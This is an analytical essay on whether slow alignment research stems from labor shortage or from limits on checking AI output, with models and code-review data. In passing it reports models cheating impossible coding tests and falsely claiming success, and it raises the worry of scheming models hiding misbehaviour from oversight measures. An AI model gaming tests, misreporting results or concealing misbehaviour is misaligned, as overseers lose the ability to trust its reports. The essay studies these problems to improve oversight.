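# Labor shortage or verification limits in AI research: which measurable signals would tell them apart

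## Two explanations for slow alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems better at tasks. A capabilities researcher might change how a model is trained, run the new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and keep the change if the score goes up. An alignment researcher might decide whether several dozen experiments on a new model, taken together, justify believing that the model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

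Recent assessments put alignment behind capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A preprint, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, presents evidence that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, which would widen the gap. Calling alignment research "slower" is imprecise, because the two fields have no common unit of progress. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher wrote for colleagues on the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI), acknowledges this and proposes a better test, asking whether alignment methods for a given level of capability are ready by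 the time systems reach that level, which a field can fail even while making steady progress.

The labor scarcity explanation is that alignment research is slow mainly because it has too few researchers, human or AI, and too few other resources. The verification limits explanation is that it is slow mainly because its results are hard to check, so more workers produce more claims but little additional reliable knowledge. The disagreement was hard to settle while humans did all the research, because nobody could multiply the number of alignment researchers and observe the effect. AI agents that write code, run experiments and draft papers make something close to that experiment possible.

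### How the two fields check their work

An auto-graded task is one that a program can score, such as making code run faster while it still passes fixed tests. A judgment-graded task is one that only an expert can score, such as assessing whether an argument for a model's safety holds. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, and "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree.

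Some fuzzy tasks pose no problem. People easily recognize pictures of buses, for example, though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture one of a bus. The worrying tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard to supervise". Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly traveled. Most 19th-century physicists accepted it without good evidence, and the field abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

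Even within alignment research, tasks span a wide range. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) places at one end tasks such as training a sparse autoencoder (a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model) on a given layer with given settings. At the other end, it places defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident the test measures the right thing.

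Capabilities research can more often be graded automatically because the properties it targets are mostly easy to measure. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take a misaligned action, but they cannot safely observe this in advance. They instead use proxies such as behavioral tests, probes of a model's internals, and trials on weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply.

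A project's field only loosely predicts how easy its results are to check, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known alignment failures, with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to score the results. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study on its Alignment Science blog, reports that the agents' best method for deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. In the study's limitations section, Anthropic cautions that such results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Capabilities research also takes creativity and taste in choosing experiments, as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and no benchmark measures those directly. Even a task that seems well defined can require judgment. An agent that searches a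 model for bad behavior must decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A fair comparison therefore has to sort research by task rather than by field.

### The labor scarcity explanation

The clearest published statement of this view is *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). Aschenbrenner compared roughly 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. He argued that the failure to make much progress was "~zero evidence that alignment isn't tractable", because an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4. He added that alignment was becoming an experimental science, in which researchers can test ideas on real models. If that is right, skill in ordinary machine learning transfers, and the many people who have it could work on alignment.

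In its strongest form, the labor shortage explanation covers more than the number of researchers. A field can also be short of compute, engineering support, experienced supervisors or AI labor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes a related view of the danger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

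Leike (2026), who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives a recent version of this argument in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his colleagues' research time. Most of the rest is engineering, which AI systems are taking over. Even if nobody manages to automate taste, he expects the same people to get far more done. He also thinks much of the field is already measurable. In automated auditing, for example, one AI system tries to provoke misbehavior in another and a third grades the exchange, which gives researchers an imperfect score to improve.

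These arguments support the labor view less firmly than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner shows that slow progress under low effort is weak evidence that a problem is hard. This removes an argument for the rival explanation but doesn't support his own, since low effort is compatible with a problem of any difficulty. He also concedes that humans will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, which is a verification problem. Leike's observation describes where the hours go today, but an activity that takes few hours can still limit progress once machines have sped up everything around it. The number of people has also changed since 2023. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete AI safety programs in 2026. If labor is still scarce, the scarcity is probably not at the entry level.

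### The verification limits explanation

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They claim that such an assessment could look compelling and be badly wrong even if every agent is honest.

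The assessment is difficult because it requires two tasks that are graded by judgment: deciding how much evidence a proxy provides about the property of interest, and adding up evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each give some reason to think the next model is safe. Together they are strong evidence if their possible errors are independent, but if they all rest on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and that theory is false, they fail together. The total can therefore be overconfident even when every paper is careful and correct within its stated uncertainty.

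Human research has these weaknesses too, but there are reasons to expect them to be worse in AI research. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. Agents that share weights and training data tend to err in the same direction. And some arguments about very advanced systems may be too hard for any human to follow.

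Other sciences recover from bad judgment because later work exposes it, but alignment research may not be able to. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Alignment Team, explains why by comparing alignment with making money. A developer could train an AI system to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real wallet, then a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the progression is gradual, and a reckless firm could learn something even from the last step. With superintelligent AI, the direct experiment is to deploy a possibly misaligned system and see whether catastrophe follows, and nobody could correct the mistake if it did. The safe substitutes are indirect. The most tempting one is to train agents to produce what looks to human evaluators like good alignment research, which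 selects for research that looks good whether or not it is.

How much this matters depends on how far lessons from present models apply to superhuman ones and how continuous the progress between them is. The note describes both as open questions. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can make many small mistakes and learn from them.

Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument and do not measure how many errors slip past reviewers. They cite developers' own figures from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Evaluators knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, so every claim of success was easy to expose. The figures show that models produce convincing bad work, but not that competent reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge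 that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

Some of the better evidence for the verification view comes from Leike, who is optimistic about alignment. He reports that his team's work on scalable oversight (methods by which AI systems help humans evaluate AI output) focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. The team was well resourced and working directly on the problem of checking AI output. However, his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labeled answers may not benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had nothing to improve. That cause would be specific to those tasks, and one stalled project is not enough to establish a limit on verification.

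### Other fields have this problem too

Carlsmith takes evaluation problems seriously but asks why they should slow alignment in particular. Capabilities researchers also have to deal with models that cheat on coding tasks or praise a researcher's mistaken plan. Companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases must evaluate work that no simple score can measure, so they have a large financial incentive to solve these problems. Any methods they develop should help alignment research too. Until such methods exist, poor evaluation also slows the automation of capabilities research.

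He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge "number go up" work by a metric. They test claims in "normal science", such as biology or physics, with experiments and mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can do little except think and argue. He considers much of alignment research normal science, and in some respects unusually convenient science, because experiments on AI models run at computer speed and researchers can look inside the models. He is fairly optimistic about this part of alignment research.

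Carlsmith gives three reasons why this comfort is limited. First, a failed training run wastes a company's time and money, but a flaw in the argument that a dangerous system is safe might leave no chance to try again. Second, help from other sciences might arrive too late if companies automate capabilities research first and turn to fields like biology only when their systems are much more powerful. Third, part of alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong or assembling the overall case for a system's safety, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement on such questions. His division suggests that labor could be the main constraint on empirical alignment work while verification constrains conceptual work, in which case measurements averaged across both would not accurately describe either.

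*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, fits neither explanation neatly. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which is that the field's productivity is limited by how capable AI systems are and will therefore rise along with the risks. Some forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. This is a scarcity view in a broad sense, since institutions are a resource, but it implies that adding labor may not raise output. An organization that cannot absorb more research will show little gain from a thousand extra agents even if every result is easy to check, and an observer who looks only at output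 could mistake that for a verification limit.

### Review capacity and review accuracy

"Checking is the bottleneck" can mean that either review capacity or review accuracy is too low. Capacity is the number of hours of competent checking available, and a shortage of it is a labor shortage, which hiring fixes. Accuracy is how often checking reaches the right verdict. A verification limit, in the strict sense, is a limit on accuracy that remains however many reviewers an organization hires.

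A small model makes the difference exact. Let *s* be the share of flaws that no available reviewer can see, because all of them have the same blind spot. Let each reviewer catch any other flaw with probability *p*, independently of the rest. With *n* reviewers, the share of flaws that everyone misses is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *s* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, one reviewer misses 60% of the flaws, three together miss 30%, and six miss about 21%. Adding more reviewers after that helps very little, because the share of missed flaws cannot fall below 20%. The labor scarcity explanation accounts for the misses that decline as *n* grows, while verification limits account for the 20% that remain. Real reviewers are not independent, and *s* can differ a great deal between a coding bug and a theory of how models generalize.

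Capacity is probably short. MATS Research, an organization that trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. AI tools seem to make experience more valuable, because senior engineers notice bad design in generated code that junior engineers often accept. These findings are impressions rather than counts of hours, but they describe a labor shortage among the people who check the work.

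There is less evidence for a limit on accuracy. Carlsmith notes that human experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and they cannot all be right. He also imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trying to evaluate a new result in string theory. They would probably fail, even if the job were broken into pieces and AI systems debated the points in front of them. Hiring string theorists would help where hiring more crowd workers would not, so the problem at this stage is still a shortage of competent labor. But string theorists faced with superhuman work in their own field might be in the same position as the crowd workers, with nobody more competent left to hire. The boundary between labor scarcity and a strict verification limit therefore depends on how capable the AI systems are, and it can move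 from one model generation to the next.

The two problems are easy to confuse in practice. Reviewers with too many AI-generated papers to check will make more mistakes, which looks like poor accuracy but is caused by a lack of hours. Adding AI reviewers can create the opposite confusion. It multiplies the hours of checking, but if the reviewers share weights with the agents they check, they may also share their blind spots, and *s* stays the same or rises.

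### What depends on the answer

If alignment research is short of labor in general, the remedy is to give alignment teams more staff, funding, compute and agents. If it is short of review capacity, the money should go to people who can judge research, and hiring more junior researchers may lengthen the review queue before it shortens it. Africa comes close to this second position. He thinks AI is rapidly automating the execution of experiments, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good judgment. Here too, success depends on accuracy, because the advice assumes that these researchers would tend to converge on the right answers.

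If the accuracy of checking is the limit, adding staff or agents won't improve reliability much until checking methods improve. That would favor research on scalable oversight and on predicting when a model that performs well on checkable tasks will also perform well on uncheckable ones.

A wrong diagnosis is harmful in either direction. A company that treats an accuracy problem as a labor shortage will assign thousands of agents to alignment and get a large, persuasive body of research with the same blind spot throughout, perhaps just when it has to decide whether to release a system. A company that treats a labor shortage as an accuracy problem will hold back agents that could have done useful work, while capabilities research continues at full speed. Carlsmith calls it a recipe for disaster if safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans during that period, unless the problem needs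 little labor or developers slow down considerably. Experiments that test checking methods are worth running under either diagnosis, and agents could run them. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in research and measure whether people who missed them unaided can find them with AI help.

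## How a signal can separate two bottlenecks

Asking researchers how they spend their day is not enough to identify a verification limit. If those who work with AI agents spend most of their hours checking the agents' results, verification may be the bottleneck, but a labor shortage can produce the same pattern.

### Research as producing and checking

Treat a research task as two steps. Someone produces a result, which takes *P* hours, and someone checks it, which takes *C* hours. If AI makes production *k* times faster and leaves checking as it was, the total falls from *P* + *C* to *P*/*k* + *C*. The speedup, meaning the time the task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI at equal quality, is

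*S* = (*P* + *C*) / (*P*/*k* + *C*)

Let *c* be the share of the original time that went to checking, *C*/(*P* + *C*). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *P* + *C* gives

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *c*)/*k* + *c*)

As *k* grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and *S* approaches 1/*c*. If checking took one-sixth of the original time, the task can get at most six times faster, even if production becomes instantaneous. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) applies it to organizations and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

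If AI made production ten times faster, a task that needs 10 hours of production and 2 hours of checking would drop from 12 hours to 3, a speedup of 4, and checking would grow from 17% of the total time to 67%. A task that needs 10 hours of each would drop from 20 hours to 11, a speedup of only 1.8, and checking would grow from 50% to 91%.

The numbers are invented, but the rise doesn't depend on them. With AI, checking takes up a share *C*/(*P*/*k* + *C*) of the time, which equals *c* × *S*. The share therefore rises whenever faster production shortens the task and checking time stays the same. A manager who knows only that the share rose can conclude that production got faster.

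The size of the rise in the checking share is more useful, provided someone measured the share beforehand. If each result takes as long to check as before, dividing the new share by the speedup gives the old share, as 67% divided by 4 gives 17%. A higher figure means each result now takes longer to check. Suppose agents do the first task in such an unfamiliar way that checking takes 4 hours instead of 2. The total is then 5 hours, the speedup is 2.4 and the checking share is 80%. Dividing 80% by 2.4 gives 33%, twice the original share, which would be evidence that the agents' output is harder to check than human output.

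It would still leave the main question open, because hours measure how long checking takes, not how accurate it is. A time sheet shows two hours of review whether the reviewer caught every flaw or half of them.

### How much a signal should change belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

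Suppose an observer starts at even odds between labor scarcity and verification limits, then sees a signal that had a probability of 0.6 under labor scarcity and 0.5 under verification limits. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.2, which raises belief in labor scarcity from 50% to about 55%. If the signal had a probability of only 0.1 under verification limits, the ratio would be 6 and belief would rise to about 86%. The probability under labor scarcity is the same in both cases, so the larger shift comes from the signal's lower probability under verification limits, which is easy to overlook. A rising checking share is close to certain under both explanations once AI speeds up production, so its ratio is close to 1.

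A missing signal is also evidence. If the signal with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9, and belief in labor scarcity drops from 50% to about 31%. If the weaker signal doesn't appear, belief drops only to about 44%.

Ten weak signals with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of about 6, as much as the single strong signal, but only if they are independent under each explanation. Answers to ten survey questions from the same fifty researchers are far from independent. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about adding up correlated safety evidence applies here too.

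Nobody has measured these probabilities for alignment research, so any figures are judgments. Writing them down before the data arrive is still useful, because someone who waits can usually find a reason why any result fits the explanation they already favored.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

Development economists have worked on a similar problem. A poor country may have bad schools, bad roads, expensive credit and weak courts all at once, and a government with the capacity to fix only one or two of them. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that reformers should stop working through long lists and look for the binding constraint, the one whose relaxation would raise growth most. They start from an equation for what happens to welfare when a distortion changes:

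d*u*/d*τ*ⱼ = −*λ*ⱼ + Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ ∂(*μ*ᵢˢ − *μ*ᵢᵖ)/∂*τ*ⱼ

Here *u* is the welfare of the average person and *τ*ⱼ is the size of distortion *j*, such as a tax or a market failure. The multiplier *λ*ⱼ is the gain from reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring its effects elsewhere, and is zero when the constraint does not bind. The sum accounts for the effects elsewhere, using the gap for each activity *i* between what a bit more of it is worth to society (*μ*ᵢˢ) and to the people who carry it out (*μ*ᵢᵖ).

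The largest distortion is not necessarily the binding constraint. Heavy taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost no harm in an economy where few firms want to invest anyway. Similarly, reviewing in a research field can be visibly poor without being what slows the field down.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. When tariffs protect both a finished product and its parts, cutting the tariff on parts makes the product still more profitable. The country already overproduces it, so welfare can fall. A laboratory that adds agents to write drafts for overworked reviewers could be harmed in a similar way if the reviewers respond by reading less carefully. Because such interactions are hard to predict, Hausmann and colleagues recommend targeting the constraints with the largest direct effects.

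Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner's *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008) turned the approach into a practical guide to finding binding constraints. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (2021) takes four tests from the work of Hausmann and his coauthors. If a factor is the binding constraint, its price should be high, relaxing the constraint should raise output, people should be trying to get around it, and those who need the factor least should do best. Santos and Hani add that a factor binds only when it is scarcer than the factors used alongside it, so it can't be tested in isolation.

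A bottleneck has a high shadow price, which is how much one more unit of an input would add to output, whether or not anyone pays for it. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 40 drafts a week. Each draft needs 2 hours of review, and the reviewers have 60 hours a week, so they can check 30 drafts. One more hour of review adds half a checked result, while one more hour of drafting adds nothing. Once the laboratory has 80 hours of review, another hour adds nothing unless the agents produce more drafts.

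Review hours inside a laboratory have no market price, but an observer could estimate their value from how long drafts wait, how much more senior reviewers earn than junior ones, and what a team would give up to get another reviewer. High values point to a shortage of review capacity, which supports the labor scarcity explanation. If there is a strict limit on how accurately reviewers can check work, another ordinary reviewer would be worth little because they would mostly miss the same flaws as the others. Organizations would instead bid for better checking methods or for problems whose answers they already know. Salaries are a poor guide because many alignment researchers could work on capabilities, and a hiring boom there would raise their pay even if more of them would add little to alignment.

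Relaxing a bottleneck should raise output. Santos and Hani compare Ghana and Thailand. By 2005, schooling in Ghana was not far behind where France had been in 1995, yet Ghana's income per person stagnated. Thailand made less progress in schooling, but its income boomed. A lack of schooling was apparently not Ghana's bottleneck.

In research, the test is to add researchers or agents and count both the claims they produce and the validated output, meaning results that survive an independent check. Both counts should rise if labor is the bottleneck, but if verification is the bottleneck, the increase should be mostly in claims.

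A flat result is hard to interpret because the added labor may lack the necessary skills. A country can add years of schooling without adding much skill. Santos and Hani cite a study of ten developing countries, in six of which at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Similarly, a laboratory that adds a thousand agents unable to design a sound experiment has not relieved its labor shortage, and their failure to raise validated output would be little evidence about whether verification is the bottleneck.

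Almost every organization works around some bottleneck, so the kind of workaround is more informative than its existence. Teams short of labor recruit from neighboring fields, contract out routine work or give it to AI agents. Teams that don't trust their own checks are more likely to change what they study. They might pick questions that a program can score, build models with a known flaw to test whether a method finds it, or accept a result only when two unrelated methods agree. The use of AI reviewers could indicate either bottleneck, because a team might want them to save time or to find mistakes that people cannot see.

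One sign that an input is scarce is that those who need it least do best. The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where many of the few animals that thrive are camels and very few are hippopotamuses. Hippopotamuses need much more water than camels, so water is probably the scarce input.

The equivalent in research is to compare projects that need a lot of labor but are easy to check, such as collecting thousands of human answers for a test with a fixed answer key, with projects that need little labor but are hard to check, such as writing a ten-page argument about what a behavioral test shows. Labor scarcity predicts that the argument will do relatively well, while verification limits predict that the data collection will. Because these predictions are opposite, the likelihood ratio could be large. A simpler version of this test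 compares speedups on auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks.

The comparison has to count only labor that is still scarce. Running ten thousand benchmark trials once took a person many hours, but an agent now does most of it. If projects of that kind flourish, it may be mainly because AI has relieved a labor shortage there, rather than because their results are easy to check.

### Causes that can imitate either pattern

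Suppose an observer adds a third explanation, scarce compute, to the two considered so far and gives each a probability of one-third. A signal then appears that had a probability of 0.6 under either labor scarcity or scarce compute, and 0.1 under verification limits. The probability of verification limits falls to about 8%, but labor scarcity and scarce compute are tied at 46%. With only the original two explanations, the same signal raised the probability of labor scarcity to 86%.

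The two-step model shows how easily this can happen. The table adds one task in which an experiment spends 6 hours waiting or running on machines that AI does not speed up, and another in which a weak model only doubles the speed of production.

| Illustrative task | Hours without AI (production, machine time, checking) | Hours with AI | Speedup | Checking share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | 10, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 4.0 | 67% |
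| Slow to check | 10, 0, 10 | 1, 0, 10 | 1.8 | 91% |
| Scarce compute | 10, 6, 2 | 1, 6, 2 | 2.0 | 22% |
| Weak model | 10, 0, 2 | 5, 0, 2 | 1.7 | 29% |

The speedups in the last three rows are nearly the same, so a disappointing speedup could come from slow checking, slow machines or a poor model. The checking share identifies the slow-to-check task, as long as the records include machine time. If they covered only human hours, the compute-starved task would have a checking share of 67%.

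Compute shortages are a serious possibility. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists compute bottlenecks among the things that could hold back the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic suggests that chip production, the electricity grid or the bandwidth between machines could be the binding constraint on AI progress. The broad form of the labor scarcity explanation counts compute as a missing resource. But if a company adds researchers who wait in the same queue for machines, validated output will stay flat, and an observer could easily mistake this for a verification limit. Recording queue times, or giving some teams more compute but no more staff, would help distinguish a compute shortage from a verification limit.

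Poor results from weak models can also look like a verification limit. Agents may do badly on judgment-graded tasks because they lack the ability, even though experts can easily see that the work is bad. If reviewers reject the work quickly and agree on why, checking works and the problem is in production. Repeating the tasks with a stronger model should shrink a production problem, while a problem with the accuracy of checking may persist or even grow as the remaining mistakes become harder to notice.

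Poor tooling can have a similar effect. An agent might lack access to a company's data or be unable to restart a failed job, leaving a researcher to move files and rerun code. If the researcher logs those hours as "reviewing AI work", the checking share rises even though nobody was judging a result. Chan and colleagues warn that even in controlled tests, scores can depend on how the evaluators set up the task and on the software that connects the model to its tools. An alignment team whose agents seem slow may have a worse setup than the capabilities team, in which case better software would produce a gain without any change in staff or reviewing.

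Commercial incentives affect both the research and the data about it. If a company gives its best people and most of its compute to capabilities, its alignment research will be slow for lack of resources, however easy the results are to check. The company may also have people who can review AI output but choose not to use them because review takes time and money, which is why Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that takes place. Low review hours at such a company would not mean that its work is easy to check. Outsiders may also see a skewed set of evaluation results, since companies are likely to publish strong ones for marketing and recruiting and may leave out weak ones.

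Comparing tasks within one company, using the same model, tools and compute budget, removes some of these differences, but not all, because alignment and capabilities teams also differ in what they need from machines and tools. A more convincing test changes one input at a time. If adding compute raises validated output and adding reviewers does not, the company has evidence that compute is the tighter limit, which a comparison of averages could not provide.

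### Signals that arrive in time

A leading signal changes before the outcome it is meant to predict, and a lagging signal changes with the outcome or after it. Failed replications are a lagging signal of whether a laboratory's alignment results are reliable, because no one can try to repeat the results until they are finished, and by then they may already be in use.

In the laboratory that produces 40 drafts a week and checks 30, the backlog grows by 10 drafts a week. After twelve weeks, 120 drafts are waiting, and a new one will wait four weeks for review. Output stays at 30 checked results a week the whole time, so the first sign of trouble is the growing backlog.

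Leading signals can also stop working. Suppose the reviewers, under pressure, cut each review from 2 hours to 90 minutes. They can now check 40 drafts a week, so the backlog stops growing and output rises by a third. If the shorter reviews let more flaws through, the first clear sign may come months later, when other researchers fail to replicate the results. Anyone tracking backlog also needs to track time per review and some measure of accuracy.

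How early a signal must come depends on how long the response takes. A company that plans to release a model in nine months and needs six months to recruit and train reviewers can use only what it learns in the next three months. A replication study that takes a year would not help with that decision, even if it is the most accurate measure available.

Early signals are usually less accurate, since more can happen between the signal and the outcome. Chan and colleagues treat AI systems' scores on research tasks as a leading indicator of how far companies could automate AI research. They caution that the scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is, because real projects have vaguer goals and messier feedback than tests do. The scores measure what systems could do, so they also provide little evidence about whether people are catching the systems' mistakes.

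Someone also has to check whether a leading signal is predictive, by recording its value now and comparing it with later replications and errors. These slower measures therefore remain necessary even where they arrive too late for the first decision. But they can also miss a bad outcome if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior, a possibility that Chan and colleagues raise. A signal that had correctly predicted that outcome would then look like a false alarm.

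A seeded-error test avoids part of the delay. Experimenters plant known flaws in research outputs and count how many the reviewers find, so they can estimate review accuracy within days or weeks. They can repeat the test with more reviewers, or with more time per review, to see whether fewer flaws are missed, as would be expected if labor were the bottleneck. The estimate covers only flaws the experimenters thought to plant. If they share the reviewers' blind spots, the test will omit the flaws that matter most to the verification limits explanation, and reviewers will look more accurate than they are.

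## Human time spent reviewing AI output

The review share is the hours people spend reviewing AI output divided by all the hours they spend on research. If five researchers work a total of 200 hours in a week and spend 50 of them reviewing what their agents produced, the share is 25%. The share excludes the hours that agents and machines run. Those need a separate record, because a researcher with four agents can spend the whole day reviewing while the agents do almost everything else.

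A rise in the share of human time spent reviewing AI output is weak evidence by itself, because faster production raises that share whether the constraint is labor or verification. A fall is harder to interpret, because a team can cut its review hours either by getting better at checking or by giving up on it. Most of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from code review, where researchers can count comments and approvals but can rarely measure hours.

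### Reviewing, steering and debugging

Someone who works with an AI agent switches between reviewing, steering and debugging within minutes. Reviewing means examining output to decide whether to accept it, as when she looks at a plot the agent made and suspects the agent used the wrong data. She is steering when she tells the agent to redo the plot. If the new run crashes and she spends an hour finding out why, she is debugging, which means repairing a fault that somebody has already noticed. Chan and colleagues use nearly the same categories in their list of activities for companies to track.

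How a company defines review time can affect the reported share of working hours more than any change in the agents. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week includes 8 hours of reviewing, 6 of steering and 6 of debugging. Review time is 20% of the week if only reviewing counts and 50% if all three count. A company that switched definitions between two reports could show a trend where there was none. Publishing the three numbers separately would prevent this. It would also be more useful, because steering and debugging hours depend mostly on how good the agents and tools are, while reviewing hours depend more on how hard finished work is to judge.

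Whether time counts as review depends more on the purpose of the activity than on what is on the screen. A researcher who reruns an experiment to check an agent's result is reviewing, though she appears to be running an experiment. In alignment research, reading hundreds of a model's answers to find out whether it deceives people is the research itself, but software that tracks screen activity might log those hours as review.

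Measures of human review also depend on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. For 40.1% of the changes that agents wrote, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for changes that people wrote was 21.5%. For counting validated output, this developer is an author checking her own work, so agents' changes get less independent review than human ones. Counting her as an independent reviewer would reverse that comparison.

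### Where the hours can come from

Chan and colleagues propose having an AI system watch researchers' screens and sort their time into categories, such as designing experiments, writing code or reviewing AI output. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and track them over months. The system can't measure how hard someone is concentrating, and it misses thinking done away from the screen, such as on the way home, which may be where much of the checking happens in conceptual work. The shares can also shift because the company changed its priorities. Employees may object to the surveillance. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate and expect it to improve as AI tools take over the tracking.

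Code-review logs already exist. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it or approve it before it merges into the shared code. The log records when each step happened, so an observer can see how many pull requests a person reviewed, how many comments each one received and how long it waited, but not how long the person spent reviewing it. A pull request opened on Monday and approved on Thursday may have taken only ten minutes to review. To estimate hours, a company could ask reviewers to time a random sample of reviews, then scale up the result. It would also have to exclude bots, which produced about 38% of the review entries in one company's logs. The logs may also miss reviews of work other than code, such as a memo arguing that an evaluation shows a model to be safe.

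Agent transcripts, the records of what a person and an agent wrote to each other, cover more kinds of work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, suggest using them to measure how precisely people specify a task, how far they probe the agent's choices, how often and how long they inspect its output, and how much they revise its documentation. Most of these measures need internal data, and nobody has piloted them. Inspection time is also hard to infer from gaps between messages, because a person who replies twenty minutes after an agent's answer could have been reading it carefully or taking a break.

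### Code review at two companies

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck, but it gave no review hours or queue lengths. It said the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If each line still took as long to review, an engineer who used to spend 5 hours a week on review would need 40.

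Anthropic now has an automated version of Claude, its AI model, review every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the result is some evidence that AI review can improve accuracy as well as add reviewing time. But the sample includes only missed bugs, so it can't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms Claude raised.

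*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and the mix of reviews changed.

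| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

People at the company were probably reviewing more pull requests than before. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people looked at about 2.4 times as many even though the share they looked at fell from 89% to 68%. They commented on about 1.7 times as many, although that share fell from 39% to 21%. Much of the additional work was quick. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Total review hours may have risen or fallen, and nobody can compute the company's review share from these logs.

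Overall completion times can hide delays in human review. He and colleagues tracked the time within which a company finished 90% of its merged pull requests, counting from the first piece of code. This time peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful review.

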